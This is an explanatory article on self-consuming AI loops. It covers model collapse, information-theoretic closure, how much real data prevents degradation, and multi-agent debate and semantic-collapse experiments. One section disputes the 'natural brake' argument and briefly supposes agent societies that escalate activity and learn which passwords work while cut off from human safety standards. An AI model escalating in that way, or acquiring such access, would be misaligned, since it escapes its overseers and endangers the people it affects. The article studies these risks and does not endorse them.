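# What counts as fresh information in a self-consuming AI loop

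## What is a self-consuming AI loop, and when is it closed?

A self-consuming AI loop is a process in which the output of AI systems repeatedly becomes the input of AI systems. These systems are mostly language models, which learn to predict text from very large collections of it and can then write their own. In a training loop, the text they write is used as training data, which changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. In a conversation loop, models only read the text and reply to it, without changing the weights.

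Wikipedia editions in small languages are an everyday example of a training loop. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. When a language has little other text online, Wikipedia is an obvious source of training data. A model trained on those articles learns partly from an earlier model's mistakes and repeats them when it translates new articles for Wikipedia.

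*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes the simplest form of this loop. A language model writes a batch of texts, trains on them, and repeats the process for a set number of generations. A control starts from the same model and uses the same training procedure and amount of text, but trains on fresh real text in every generation. Since both models get the extra training, any difference between them must come from the source of the text. Loops outside the laboratory usually use a mix of the two sources. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write each round's training data as a mixture, with one number for the share that the model supplied.

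Two chatbots arguing with each other form a conversation loop. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, gave pairs of models opposite sides of 20 controversial topics and let each debate run for 20 turns. When Google's Gemini Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini debated school uniforms, Gemini opened with mild appreciation and GPT-4o mini returned the compliment. By the later turns they were exchanging stock praise, such as "thank you once again for this enriching exchange", and hardly arguing about uniforms. Other pairs behaved differently. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, for example, tended to draw its partners into commenting on the conversation itself. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models replied to each other from a seed sentence with no instructions and no shared memory. Many of these conversations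 turned repetitive, though a cap of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) on each reply may have contributed.

The two kinds of loop feed each other, since a conversation that ends up on the web can become training data. *Technohybridism* (2026) contrasts a closed technical loop, in which models train on model output, with an open social loop, in which people and institutions select which machine-made text survives. The social loop can run without retraining. This contrast describes those two cases fairly, but a training loop can also be open and a conversation loop can also be closed, so the definition of "closed" can't depend on whether the weights change.

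### The natural brake argument

Model collapse is the name for the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on model output. Some people take comfort in it, and their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Closed loops degenerate.
2. AI agents, meaning models that act over many steps with tools, form a closed loop when they feed on one another's output.
3. So if agents start driving one another toward more activity, or more dangerous activity, the escalation will die out by itself.

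This is the natural brake argument. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) makes a related argument for a general audience, predicting that models that adjust themselves on their own output will collapse rather than become superintelligent. The article is about training, so applying its conclusion to agents, whose weights mostly stay fixed while they work, requires a further argument.

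Readers of the site objected in the comments. One agreed that a model trained entirely on its own output would collapse, but said that this is why nobody does it, and that a developer whose model gets worse can restore the old one from a backup. Another said that AI text can mislead people but has no effect on the universe, since "the Sun is always going to look like the Sun". These readers accept that closed loops decay but doubt that the loops people actually run are closed.

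The Hackaday piece drew on work by the computer scientist Hector Zenil, and the research version of the argument is more careful. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) describe their thesis as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem. They argue that a loop which only imitates its own output has no direction of improvement. They also distinguish autonomy from isolation. A scientific agent could read instruments, query databases and run experiments with little human involvement, and still be constrained by facts that its own model did not produce. They consider a loop epistemically closed to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness.

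Given that distinction, the argument for a natural brake depends mostly on premise 2, which is the subject here. Showing that no humans are involved is not enough to establish that premise.

### What closure means

Two terms come first. The *state* of a loop is everything it carries from one round to the next: weights, the conversation so far, notes, stored files. The *target* is the thing in the world, in mathematics or in human preference that the loop is supposed to get right. A loop is closed with respect to a target when

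P(next state | present state, target) = P(next state | present state).

The equation means that once you know the loop's present state, learning the truth about the target would not improve your prediction of the loop's next state. We can picture two worlds in which the loop holds exactly the same weights and files but the target differs. If the next round's outcomes have the same probabilities in both worlds, the loop is closed to that target. Random choices inside the loop do not violate the equation, because it concerns probabilities.

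Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this condition to training on AI-made data, where the training set takes the place of the present state. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) traces the idea, informational closure, to a 2006 paper by Bertschinger and others. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, used it to ask where an organism ends and its environment begins. They measure the flow of new information from environment to system in bits, so closure comes in degrees, and a system is fully closed when the flow is zero.

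Closure in this sense doesn't require that nothing gets in. As Krakauer and colleagues point out, it only requires that the system's own state already predicts whatever influence the environment has. Picture an agent that downloads a file every hour, where the agent already holds an identical copy and nobody is able to edit the original. Data arrives all day and the agent stays closed to the contents of the file. (If somebody could have edited it, finding it unchanged would be news.)

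It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and dismiss an input because it looks worthless on its own. Suppose an agent holds half of a two-part key and the other half arrives from outside. Each half alone is noise, but together they open the lock. The definition handles this case correctly because it is based on what the input adds to the present state, not on how informative the input looks in isolation.

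### Bits, and a loop that tosses its own coin

*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much you learn about one quantity by knowing another. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a quantity is the sum of −p log₂ p over its possible values, where p is the probability of each value. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a toss of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.72 bits. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the uncertainty about X before you learn Y minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

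Suppose a bag holds two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Somebody draws a coin, and the target is which kind it is, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty at the start. If the coin is tossed once and lands heads, there is an 80% chance that it is the heads-heavy kind. That leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so one real toss provides 0.28 bits of information about the target.

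Let a loop see two real tosses, and then take the coin away for good. The loop estimates the coin's bias as the share of heads, which is 0, ½ or 1. In every later round it simulates two tosses of a coin with that estimated bias, and replaces the estimate with the share of heads in the simulation. An estimate of 0 or 1 never changes again. An estimate of ½ survives a round half the time, and otherwise jumps to 0 or to 1 with equal chances. If the coin was in fact heads-heavy, the loop develops like this:

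| Simulated rounds so far | Estimate is 1 | Estimate is ½ | Estimate is 0 | Bits about the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.46 |
| one | 72% | 16% | 12% | 0.34 |
| two | 76% | 8% | 16% | 0.31 |
| in the long run | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.28 |

Each round, half of the remaining undecided estimates settle on 0 or 1, and as many turn out wrong as right. An estimate of 0 or 1 points to the correct kind of coin 94% of the time at the start, but only 80% of the time in the end. The loop starts with two tosses' worth of information and finishes with exactly one toss's worth.

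Starting with more real data doesn't stop the loop from losing information. Ten real tosses carry 0.93 bits about the coin, yet a loop that then simulates ten tosses a round also ends at 0.28 bits. Each round of simulation leaves the estimate unchanged on average, so the chance of finishing at "always heads" equals the share of heads the loop began with, which on average equals the coin's true bias. Drawing more samples each round does slow the decline. According to the general rule Zenil and colleagues give for this kind of resampling, the chance that two random draws differ shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N each round, where N is the number of draws per round. The average loss per round is therefore a tenth with ten draws and a thousandth with a thousand draws.

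The *data processing inequality* is the theorem behind the last column. It states that processing data without new input cannot increase its mutual information with its source. The proof is short, and Li and colleagues give it in two lines. Write X for the target, Z for the present state and Z′ for the next one, and count in two different orders what Z and Z′ together tell about X:

I(X;Z) + I(X;Z′ | Z) = I(X;Z′) + I(X;Z | Z′).

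The term I(X;Z′ | Z) is the information the next state Z′ adds about the target X once the present state Z is known. The loop is closed when this term is zero. Because mutual information is never negative, the chain rule then gives I(X;Z′) ≤ I(X;Z), so the state's information about the target can only stay the same or fall.

The theorem sets a ceiling but doesn't give a rate of decline. A loop that copied its state perfectly would lose nothing, and Zenil and colleagues show that a model training on its own output would ideally reproduce itself. The losses in the table come from small samples, and a collapse in a real training loop would likewise require sampling error, limited capacity or imperfect training. The inequality also doesn't link losing information to slowing down, which a natural brake on agents would require. Once the coin loop has settled on "always heads", it keeps simulating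 tosses at the same pace forever.

Tossing the real coin again raises the limit on the loop's information about the target. Li and colleagues show that with an outside input S, the bound becomes I(X;Z′) ≤ I(X;Z) + I(X;S | Z), where the added term is the information S provides about the target beyond what the loop already holds. In the settled coin loop, one new real toss adds 0.18 bits. This is less than the 0.28 bits from a first toss because the information from the two partly overlaps, but a loop that keeps both results gets back to 0.46 bits.

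### Closed to what?

The definition includes a target, so a loop is closed only with respect to a particular target. For example, the coin loop is closed with respect to the coin, but if it takes the starting number for its random simulation from the computer's clock, it is open with respect to the time of day.

A more practical case is an agent that writes a program to promise delivery dates for a shop. It runs the program on the shop's server, reads the error messages, and revises. The messages depend on facts that the agent's files don't contain, such as which software versions the server has and how long its database takes to answer. With respect to how the program behaves on that server, the loop is open. But the shopkeeper may prefer a cautious date to an attractive one that the shop sometimes misses, and nobody has told the agent. Swap this shopkeeper for one with the opposite preference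 and every error message stays the same. With respect to what the shopkeeper wants, the loop is closed, and a thousand more rounds of debugging won't help. (The exception would be a server that holds traces of the preference, old orders for instance, that the agent happens to read.)

Li and colleagues report a case of this from their own unfinished work, but give no figures. They trained a judge model to decide whether replies met users' requirements, such as being concise or following a format. In one variant, the judge had to guess the requirements from the conversation and was trained at each iteration on its own earlier verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them at every iteration until it rejected nearly all of them. Each critique still looked plausible when read alone. Although the judge read real text throughout, it had no access to the users' actual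 requirements.

The claim that agent loops are closed is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what they are closed with respect to. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an isolated society of agents by this same equation, with human safety standards as the target. That definition doesn't cover what else such a society might be learning. The natural brake would work only if agents were closed with respect to whatever their escalation depends on. A group of agents could receive no new information about what people want but still learn which passwords work, so closure with respect to human wishes alone is not reassuring.

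### Four questions for any channel

A channel is any route by which something outside the loop can affect its next state. Candidates include random sampling and the related techniques of varying prompts and adding agents. They also include verifiers, meaning anything that judges outputs, such as compilers and test suites for code and checkers for formal proofs. Other candidates are experiments, physical environments, the web, people, and other models.

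Four questions sort the inputs to a loop, and the coin example shows why each is needed. The first is whether the input depends on something the loop does not already hold. A fresh toss does, but a second copy of the old record does not. The second is whether the input bears on the target. A toss of somebody else's coin is new but unrelated to the target. An input that passes both tests is *outside information*, because it depends on the target in a way that the loop's present state does not capture.

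Information comes from outside the loop only if the loop could not have computed it from what it already holds. Suppose the loop has stored a thousand real coin tosses but never counted the heads. The count follows from the stored tosses, so it is not outside information, but the loop can't use it until something does the counting. Such a result is *computed information*, and it explains the common impression that computation creates information from nothing. Both outside and computed information can be *fresh information*, meaning information that the loop lacked and that bears on the target. A new toss raises the loop's ceiling, while a count only brings the loop closer to the ceiling it already had.

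An input opens the loop only if it changes what the loop does next. If the result of a real coin toss goes into a log that no model ever reads, the next state is the same as it would have been without the toss, so by the formula the loop is still closed.

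## What happens to a training loop that gets little or nothing from outside?

Research on this question began to grow quickly in 2023, when two groups reported model collapse in their experiments. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, had it write a new training set, fine-tuned the next model on that set, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a sample about architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, which generates pictures of faces, on a growing pool of photographs and model output. By the fifth round, the distance between its pictures and real photographs had doubled on the standard measure.

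In both experiments, though, the damage leveled off. *Position*, a critical review of this literature by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), points out that the language model's error on real text rose, fell a little and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The face model's score also reached a plateau. The review found eight definitions of collapse across 28 papers, and a good part of the disagreement in this field comes from those differences. Both experiments show collapse if it means any increase in error, but neither does if it means error that grows without limit.

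### Why variety runs out

Fariba Jangjoo, Matteo Marsili and two colleagues worked out the mechanism in a theory published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026. Foffano explains in *Lost in Retraining* that they studied a class of models completely determined by a limited set of parameters, which let them write equations for how the parameters change from round to round.

In this class of models, called exponential families, the probability of an outcome s is proportional to exp(θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …), where each φ is a measurable feature of the outcome and each θ is an adjustable weight. The usual way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed data most probable. Each feature then has the same average value under the fitted model as in the data.

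When the next model is fitted only to a batch of M samples from the current one, it reproduces the batch's chance errors. As in the coin loop, the simplest case, these errors cancel on average, so the expected value of each tracked feature's average in the next round equals its current value. This makes each average a martingale, with no tendency to return to its starting value. The averages keep changing as long as the samples differ in the features the model tracks, and stop permanently once they no longer do.

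Physicists often illustrate this with spins, which point either up (+1) or down (−1). Suppose a model's only feature is the sum of ten spins, which runs from −10 to +10, and the average sum in the real data is 4, meaning that each spin points up 70% of the time. The loop can settle only at +10 or −10, and the martingale property determines the odds. If p is the chance of ending all-up, the expected final sum is 10p − 10(1 − p), which must equal the starting value of 4, so p = (4 + 10)/20 = 70%. In those runs, the final model produces only all-up samples. In the other 30%, it produces only all-down samples, even though most spins in the real data point up.

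How fast this happens depends on how many weights are estimated from the samples. With M = 50 samples a round, the single weight is estimated from 500 individual spins. The expected variance of a spin shrinks by 1/500 each round, and 82% of it is left after 100 rounds. If the model instead has a separate weight for each of the 1,024 possible patterns of ten spins, the chance that two draws show different patterns shrinks by 1/50 each round, and about 13% of it is left after 100 rounds.

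Rare patterns disappear first. In the model with a weight for every pattern, a pattern that appears once in a batch of 50 has a 36% chance of missing the next batch. If it misses a batch, it never comes back, because the new model gives it zero probability. A pattern that appears five times has only a 0.5% chance of missing the next batch.

Total collapse, where only one outcome is left, takes much longer. In a simple resampling model, Schaeffer and colleagues note, the expected number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original data. For a web's worth of text, that is trillions of rounds, each producing a new model, so they conclude that total collapse is virtually no threat at present. They do expect real losses among rare cases, but can't tell how many or how soon.

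Other kinds of damage can appear quickly while the overall spread of the data still looks healthy. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, trained an image generator on 32,768 small photographs, then trained each successor only on its predecessor's pictures. The early models generated new images, but after several rounds the models could only copy pictures from their training set. The average distance between a generated picture and the nearest training picture fell almost exponentially. The generated pictures still covered about the same range, but they had bunched into many tight clusters.

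### One real data point per round

According to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), a single data point from the outside world was enough to prevent collapse in all the exponential families, even with infinitely more machine-made data. The equations add a new data point from the real source in every round of retraining, so a loop that runs for a thousand rounds needs a thousand of them.

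One of the cases that the physicists solved is a model of counts. Say a help desk gets 4 calls an hour on average, and the target is that average. In each round, the loop simulates 200 hours from its current estimate, adds one hour of real calls, and takes the mean of all 201 as its new estimate. Without the real hour, the estimate would sooner or later hit zero and stay there. With it, the estimate can touch zero but the next busy hour lifts it off again. (This is also why the common description of collapse as irreversible, which Xie and Hu repeat, holds only while the loop stays sealed.)

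The real hour makes up only half a percent of the data, but it still has an effect because the simulated hours move the estimate randomly, in no consistent direction. Doubling the number of simulated hours halves the real hour's influence on the estimate, but it also halves the variance of the random movement, so the balance between the two stays the same.

That balance isn't very good. In the long run the estimate averages 4, the correct value, but its typical error is about 1.4 calls, compared with 0.14 for an estimate from 200 real hours. The formula for the long-run distribution shows that the loop's estimate is exactly as accurate as one made from two real hours, however many the loop has received. After a thousand rounds it has received a thousand real hours, but it has lost nearly all of that information by averaging each hour with many simulated ones. Saving the thousand hours and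 estimating from them would have cut the typical error to 0.06.

The loop does even worse on rare events. If the true rate is one call every ten hours and the batches are large, the estimate is below about a tenth of the true value half the time. The estimate always recovers eventually, so the loop hasn't collapsed, but at most moments it would look as if it had.

It also matters that the real hour is a new one each time. Suppose somebody records one real hour with 5 calls in it and adds that same record in every round. This would also prevent collapse, but the estimate would hover around 5 forever. If the recorded hour had no calls, which has a chance of about 2%, the loop would still collapse.

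The published version of the work adds some evidence beyond exponential families. King's College London says the team saw something similar in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and that tests on larger networks are still to come.

### Avoiding collapse without learning anything

A loop can also avoid collapse without outside data, for example if its fitting method includes a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible. Regularization, a penalty on extreme parameter values, works similarly, and Foffano quotes Marsili as saying that many realistic cases use it.

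We can check how this affects information with the coin loop, again using two real tosses and then two simulated ones per round. This time, we add one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to every count. The estimate can then only be ¼, ½ or ¾, so the loop never gets stuck at "always heads" and every simulation keeps some variety. But the information about which coin it was drops from 0.46 bits to 0.12 after one simulated round and 0.03 after two, and it continues to fall toward zero. The version without the prior collapsed but kept 0.28 bits forever. The loop that avoids collapse therefore ends up with less information about the coin than the one that collapsed, because the prior keeps the estimate changing and every change erases some of the information from the real tosses.

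(Not every prior helps. In the help desk example, a prior that favors low call rates leaves zero as a trap.)

A loop can also limit collapse by generating more synthetic data each round. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat retraining as a random walk in which larger batches mean shorter steps. If the batches grow fast enough, the walk stays close to its starting point. Batch size must grow faster than linearly with the round number if the fitting method is unbiased, and faster still if it is biased. If the batch doubles every round, the squared error in estimating an average levels off at twice what the original real data gave. This requires no new real data, but by round 20 the batch is about a million times its original size.

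The fact that a loop did not collapse is therefore poor evidence that it received information, since a prior, a regularizer or a big computing budget might have prevented the collapse. The first premise of the natural brake argument, that closed loops degenerate, also doesn't always hold, because a closed loop can keep producing varied output indefinitely.

### How much real data is enough?

Published answers range from "a loop needs no fresh data if it keeps its original data" to "any fixed share of synthetic data does harm". Most of them are compatible because they describe different loops.

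*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) is among the more optimistic papers. It examines what happens if developers keep all earlier data and add each round's synthetic data to it. The main proof covers linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. With T data points per round, d inputs and noise of variance σ², the first model's expected squared error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). If each round's data replaces the last, the error after n rounds is n times that. If the data accumulates, the multiplier is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The multiplier stays bounded because the newest data makes up only 1/i of the training set in round i, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the multiplier.

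A bigger pile would help in any case, so they also considered a loop that discards all earlier data but generates a larger batch each time, to match the size of the accumulated pile. The multipliers compare as follows:

| Rounds | Replace, fixed batch | Replace, growing batch | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.6 |

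The values in the middle column grow slowly but without limit, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that growth in proportion to the number of rounds is not quite enough.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters that they trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose round after round with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. By the eighth round of replacement, one model's output included the phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". An image generator trained on celebrity faces got slowly worse even with accumulation, and stopped producing details like glasses.

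The accumulating loop gets no new real data after the first round, so it is closed by the definition of closure. It keeps working because the original data is still part of its state. Accumulation only prevents forgetting. The TinyStories experiment also shows that what can serve as real data depends on the choice of target. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, but these worked well as the "real" data because the target was to write like TinyStories.

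*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and that mixing in real data doesn't cure it unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. This seems to contradict the findings above. The paper also studies linear regression, but without a loop. One model trains once on a mixture of real data and synthetic data from a faulty source. With a very large dataset, the model learns a weighted average of the two sources, so its squared error can't fall below roughly p² times the synthetic source's squared error, where p is the synthetic share. That minimum is a quarter of the source's squared error when half the data is synthetic, and one ten-thousandth when 1% is.

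"Collapse" here means that more data stops helping, which can happen while the model is still excellent. A floor of one ten-thousandth matters mainly to a company paying for ten times more data to make a nearly perfect model slightly better. The result depends on the assumption that the synthetic source has a fixed flaw. In the accumulating loop, by contrast, the synthetic data is wrong only because of sampling noise, so larger batches make it more accurate. Actual AI text probably has both kinds of error. A model's chance mistakes average out over many samples, but its systematic mistakes recur in every batch.

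Sampling noise can still ruin some models, even when all earlier data is kept. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) studies repeated maximum likelihood fitting on accumulating data. It goes further than earlier positive results by showing that models can stay close to the truth even as the real share of the data shrinks toward zero, provided that the number of samples per round grows at least as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. This result requires smoothness, which means roughly that small changes in the parameters cause only small, well-behaved changes in the probabilities. The paper also constructs families of models without this smoothness, where the first fit to real data is excellent but the second can already be badly off, even though the original data is still in the training set.

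*A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems to require more, namely a constant share of real data in every round. Its loop mixes the original dataset with the latest model's output and drops synthetic data from earlier rounds. The drift term in its error bound is multiplied by (1 − (1 − α)ⁱ)/α, where α is the real share and i is the number of rounds. With 10% real data the multiplier never exceeds 10, and with 1% it never exceeds 100. As the share goes to zero, the multiplier approaches i, so it grows steadily with each round, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe for replacement. The bound also assumes what Fu and colleagues call recursive stability, which means that changing one example in the original dataset doesn't change the output much, even many rounds later.

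A constant share of real data is enough to keep the error bounded in this loop, but the accumulation results show that other loops can manage without it. The real data in Fu and colleagues' loop is the same original dataset every time, so, like accumulation, it preserves information the loop already had. The help desk loop, by contrast, takes in new information each round but uses it very poorly. A percentage of "real data" doesn't distinguish between new information and information the loop already had.

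Percentages can also mislead when several models train on one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) simulated a model that learned from a natural source and from a second model, which had itself learned only from that source. The first model stayed stable despite training on synthetic data, while three models that learned only from each other got steadily worse. The outcome depended on whether the synthetic data came from a stable source.

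### How far the results reach large language models

Training a language model to predict text is a form of maximum likelihood, so the drift in the physicists' equations should occur there too. Its speed is different, because a language model uses the same weights for enormous numbers of sentences, and a sentence missing from one batch doesn't drop to zero probability as a missing spin pattern does. Regularization also pushes against extremes. Foffano says that the models in the theory differ from realistic neural networks.

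The other theorems also have gaps. Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately, but the constants in their bound depend on the architecture, and we would need those constants to calculate how much data a given model needs. Fu and colleagues have a result for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, but it covers only in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and not a language model whose weights change from one round to the next.

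The models used in experiments are tiny by current standards. Shumailov's group used a language model with 125 million parameters, and the largest one in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments was the same size. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) also used a model of that size, a GPT model fine-tuned repeatedly on a mixture of Wikipedia text and its own output. In that experiment, 10% real data in each round was enough to prevent collapse and keep the quality reasonable. This is encouraging, but for a developer with trillions of words of training data, 10% would mean hundreds of billions of real words in every round.

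Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the frightening results come from conditions no leading developer would accept. Developers keep their old data, add to it, filter it better over time, and generally train each new model from scratch. Under those conditions, the researchers don't expect error to rise catastrophically or without limit. Some of them also worked on the accumulation paper, so this isn't an independent assessment of it, but their description of how developers behave seems right. Their forecast is about pretraining on web data, the first and largest stage of training.

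A system that keeps updating its own weights while it works might have no archive of original data, and each version would inherit its predecessor's drift along with its text. *SIGMA* (2026) separates these two effects by running one loop that restarts from the same base model every time and another that continues from the latest weights. Such a system might also keep only the outputs that pass some test, and then the martingale no longer applies, because selection gives the drift a direction. The mechanism is different again when the weights are fixed, as in a conversation between chatbots (*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, 2026).

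Rare cases are the open problem even for careful developers, and average error is a poor measure of them. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) studies a loop in which each model trains on a fixed quota of fresh real data and a fixed quota of its immediate parent's output. It uses measurements from a single generation to estimate the probability that the loop will fail within a given number of rounds. For somebody running a loop, that estimate is probably more useful than a theorem about what happens after infinitely many rounds.

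## Do random sampling, varied prompts and extra agents add new information?

Easy remedies for a loop that is losing variety include sampling more randomly, rewording the prompts and adding more agents. All of these produce text that is new to the loop, so they can look like sources of new information.

Suppose the target is a lock's three-digit code. Three random digits have about 10 bits of entropy, as much as the code itself, but they carry no information about the code because all 1,000 combinations are equally likely whatever the code is. A loop that generates a million random guesses without trying any of them has no more information about the code than before. If R is the random input, X the target and Z the loop's state, then I(X;R | Z) = 0.

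A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a random draw picks one. A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw follows those probabilities. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, at 1 it uses the probabilities as they are, and values above 1 make them more even. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 52%, 28% and 20%. The entropy of the draw rises from 1.16 to 1.47 bits, and all of the increase is uncertainty about the random number generator's output.

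Rewording a prompt can achieve more. Suppose you ask a model when a certain shop opens on Sundays. If the opening hours were in the training data, one wording may retrieve them where another fails. That is computed information, since the model held the answer but hadn't produced it. If the hours were never in the training data, every wording will produce only a guess. A loop that writes its own prompts makes them from its current state and random numbers, so the prompts can't add any information about the target that the state didn't already contain.

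### More copies of the same model

Agents that run on the same model share its knowledge and differ only in what their prompts add. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models a debate among such agents. It represents each agent's belief as a bag of colored balls, with one color per answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball, and for every answer it receives, it adds a ball of the matching color.

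Suppose an agent has three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then hears from one identical agent. It has a 60% chance of hearing the right answer, which raises its belief to 4/6, or 67%, and a 40% chance of hearing the wrong one, which lowers its belief to 3/6, or 50%. The average is still 60%, so the belief is a martingale, as in the coin loop. Debate changes the minds of individual agents but doesn't make them more correct on average.

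A simple majority vote does better. If five agents answer independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. The vote is more likely than a single random draw to find the model's most probable answer, so the gain is again computed information. When there are two possible answers and each agent has only a 40% chance of being right, the same vote lowers the chance to 32%.

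Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting, using five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on seven benchmarks. One agent alone averaged 72%, the best form of debate 74% and voting without debate 77%. Much of the gap between debate and voting came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and five rounds of open debate scored 67%. On most of the other benchmarks, debate and voting gave similar results.

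*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that debate does improve the average belief if agents state how confident they are and the more confident agents are more often right. But the confidence comes from the models themselves. According to *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), debate messages help a judge if they carry information about the answer beyond what the judge already has. That extra information is the same conditional mutual information that defines closure. Copies of the judge's model looking at the same question have no such information, although their reasoning may save the judge some work.

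*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found diminishing returns from extra agents of any kind. Mixing different kinds of agents delayed the point where adding more stopped helping, and a different model may contain information that the first one lacks. But only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably improved the results.

### Semantic collapse

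Those debates had a question to answer and ended after a few rounds. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, studied much longer conversations with no task. They put three copies of a model into a shared text world and told them they existed in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules". Each copy saw the recent messages and older ones retrieved from a memory. Another model routed the messages but added nothing to the conversation. The researchers tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, with three runs of 1,000 rounds for each.

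The study measured lexical diversity by counting the different words used so far. It measured semantic diversity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Within-run semantic diversity is the distance between the current ten rounds and the first ten rounds of the same conversation. Cross-run semantic diversity is the average distance between separate conversations at the same point. Two other models rated the similarity of 200 pairs of excerpts without seeing the distances, and their ratings mostly agreed with the distances.

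The Vendi score measures how many distinct texts a sample effectively contains. To calculate it, one compares every text with every other, puts the similarities in a matrix, and scales the matrix so that its eigenvalues λ add up to 1. The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ). Two identical texts score 1, two unrelated texts score 2, and two texts with a similarity of 0.8 score 1.38, because their eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing the score by the number of texts gives a normalized score with a maximum of 1.

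Over 1,000 rounds, the vocabulary kept growing but the meaning hardly changed. The average distance between the second half of a conversation and its first ten rounds was only 0.19. Kong and colleagues use the term "semantic collapse" for this narrowing of the range of meanings while new words keep appearing.

"Collapse" is a strong word for some of these results. The conversations seem to have been narrow from the start and to have become somewhat narrower. The normalized Vendi score fell from 0.716 in the first third of the conversations to 0.696 in the last third. A separate analysis, based on which words occur together, found a clearer decline, from the equivalent of 2.4 topics per ten rounds at the beginning to 1.6 at the end. Vocabulary did grow, but after 500 rounds the average conversation had used 3,572 different words, only about 6% more than the 3,382 expected from drawing words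 at random with the same overall frequencies.

For comparison, the researchers took six questions from Reddit's AskReddit forum and had four models discuss them for as long as the people had. The average distance from the opening was 0.51 for people and 0.37 for models, and the normalized Vendi scores were 0.56 and 0.25. Adjusting for the fact that a Reddit thread has many more participants than a three-agent conversation reduced both gaps but didn't close them. But people on Reddit bring memories that no earlier comment contains, and often answer the original question without reading the other replies. The comparison is therefore partly between an open loop and a closed one, and doesn't isolate the difference between people and models.

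### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of changes, mostly in conversations of 200 rounds.

| Change | Effect on semantic diversity |
|---|---|
| Temperatures from 0 to 2 | No reliable gain, and large losses at 2 in two models |
| Replies of up to 1,500 tokens instead of 200 | No gain within runs; runs more alike in three of four models |
| No long-term memory | No gain within runs; runs more alike |
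| Memory retrieval that favors variety | No gain within runs; runs more alike in two of four models |
| New prompts, including personas and orders not to repeat old topics | No reliable gain, some losses |
| Three different models in one conversation | No gain within runs; runs more alike |
| Models with weaker safety training | No reliable gain |
| Internal steering that makes a model less eager to agree | No reliable change |
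| Word choice that avoids recent content | No gain within runs; runs more alike |
| Training that rewards diversity | Runs further apart, but mostly gibberish |
| 1, 5 or 10 agents instead of 3 | No consistent gain |
| Two other software frameworks for agents | No reliable gain |
| Unrelated text every 30 rounds | Brief displacement only |

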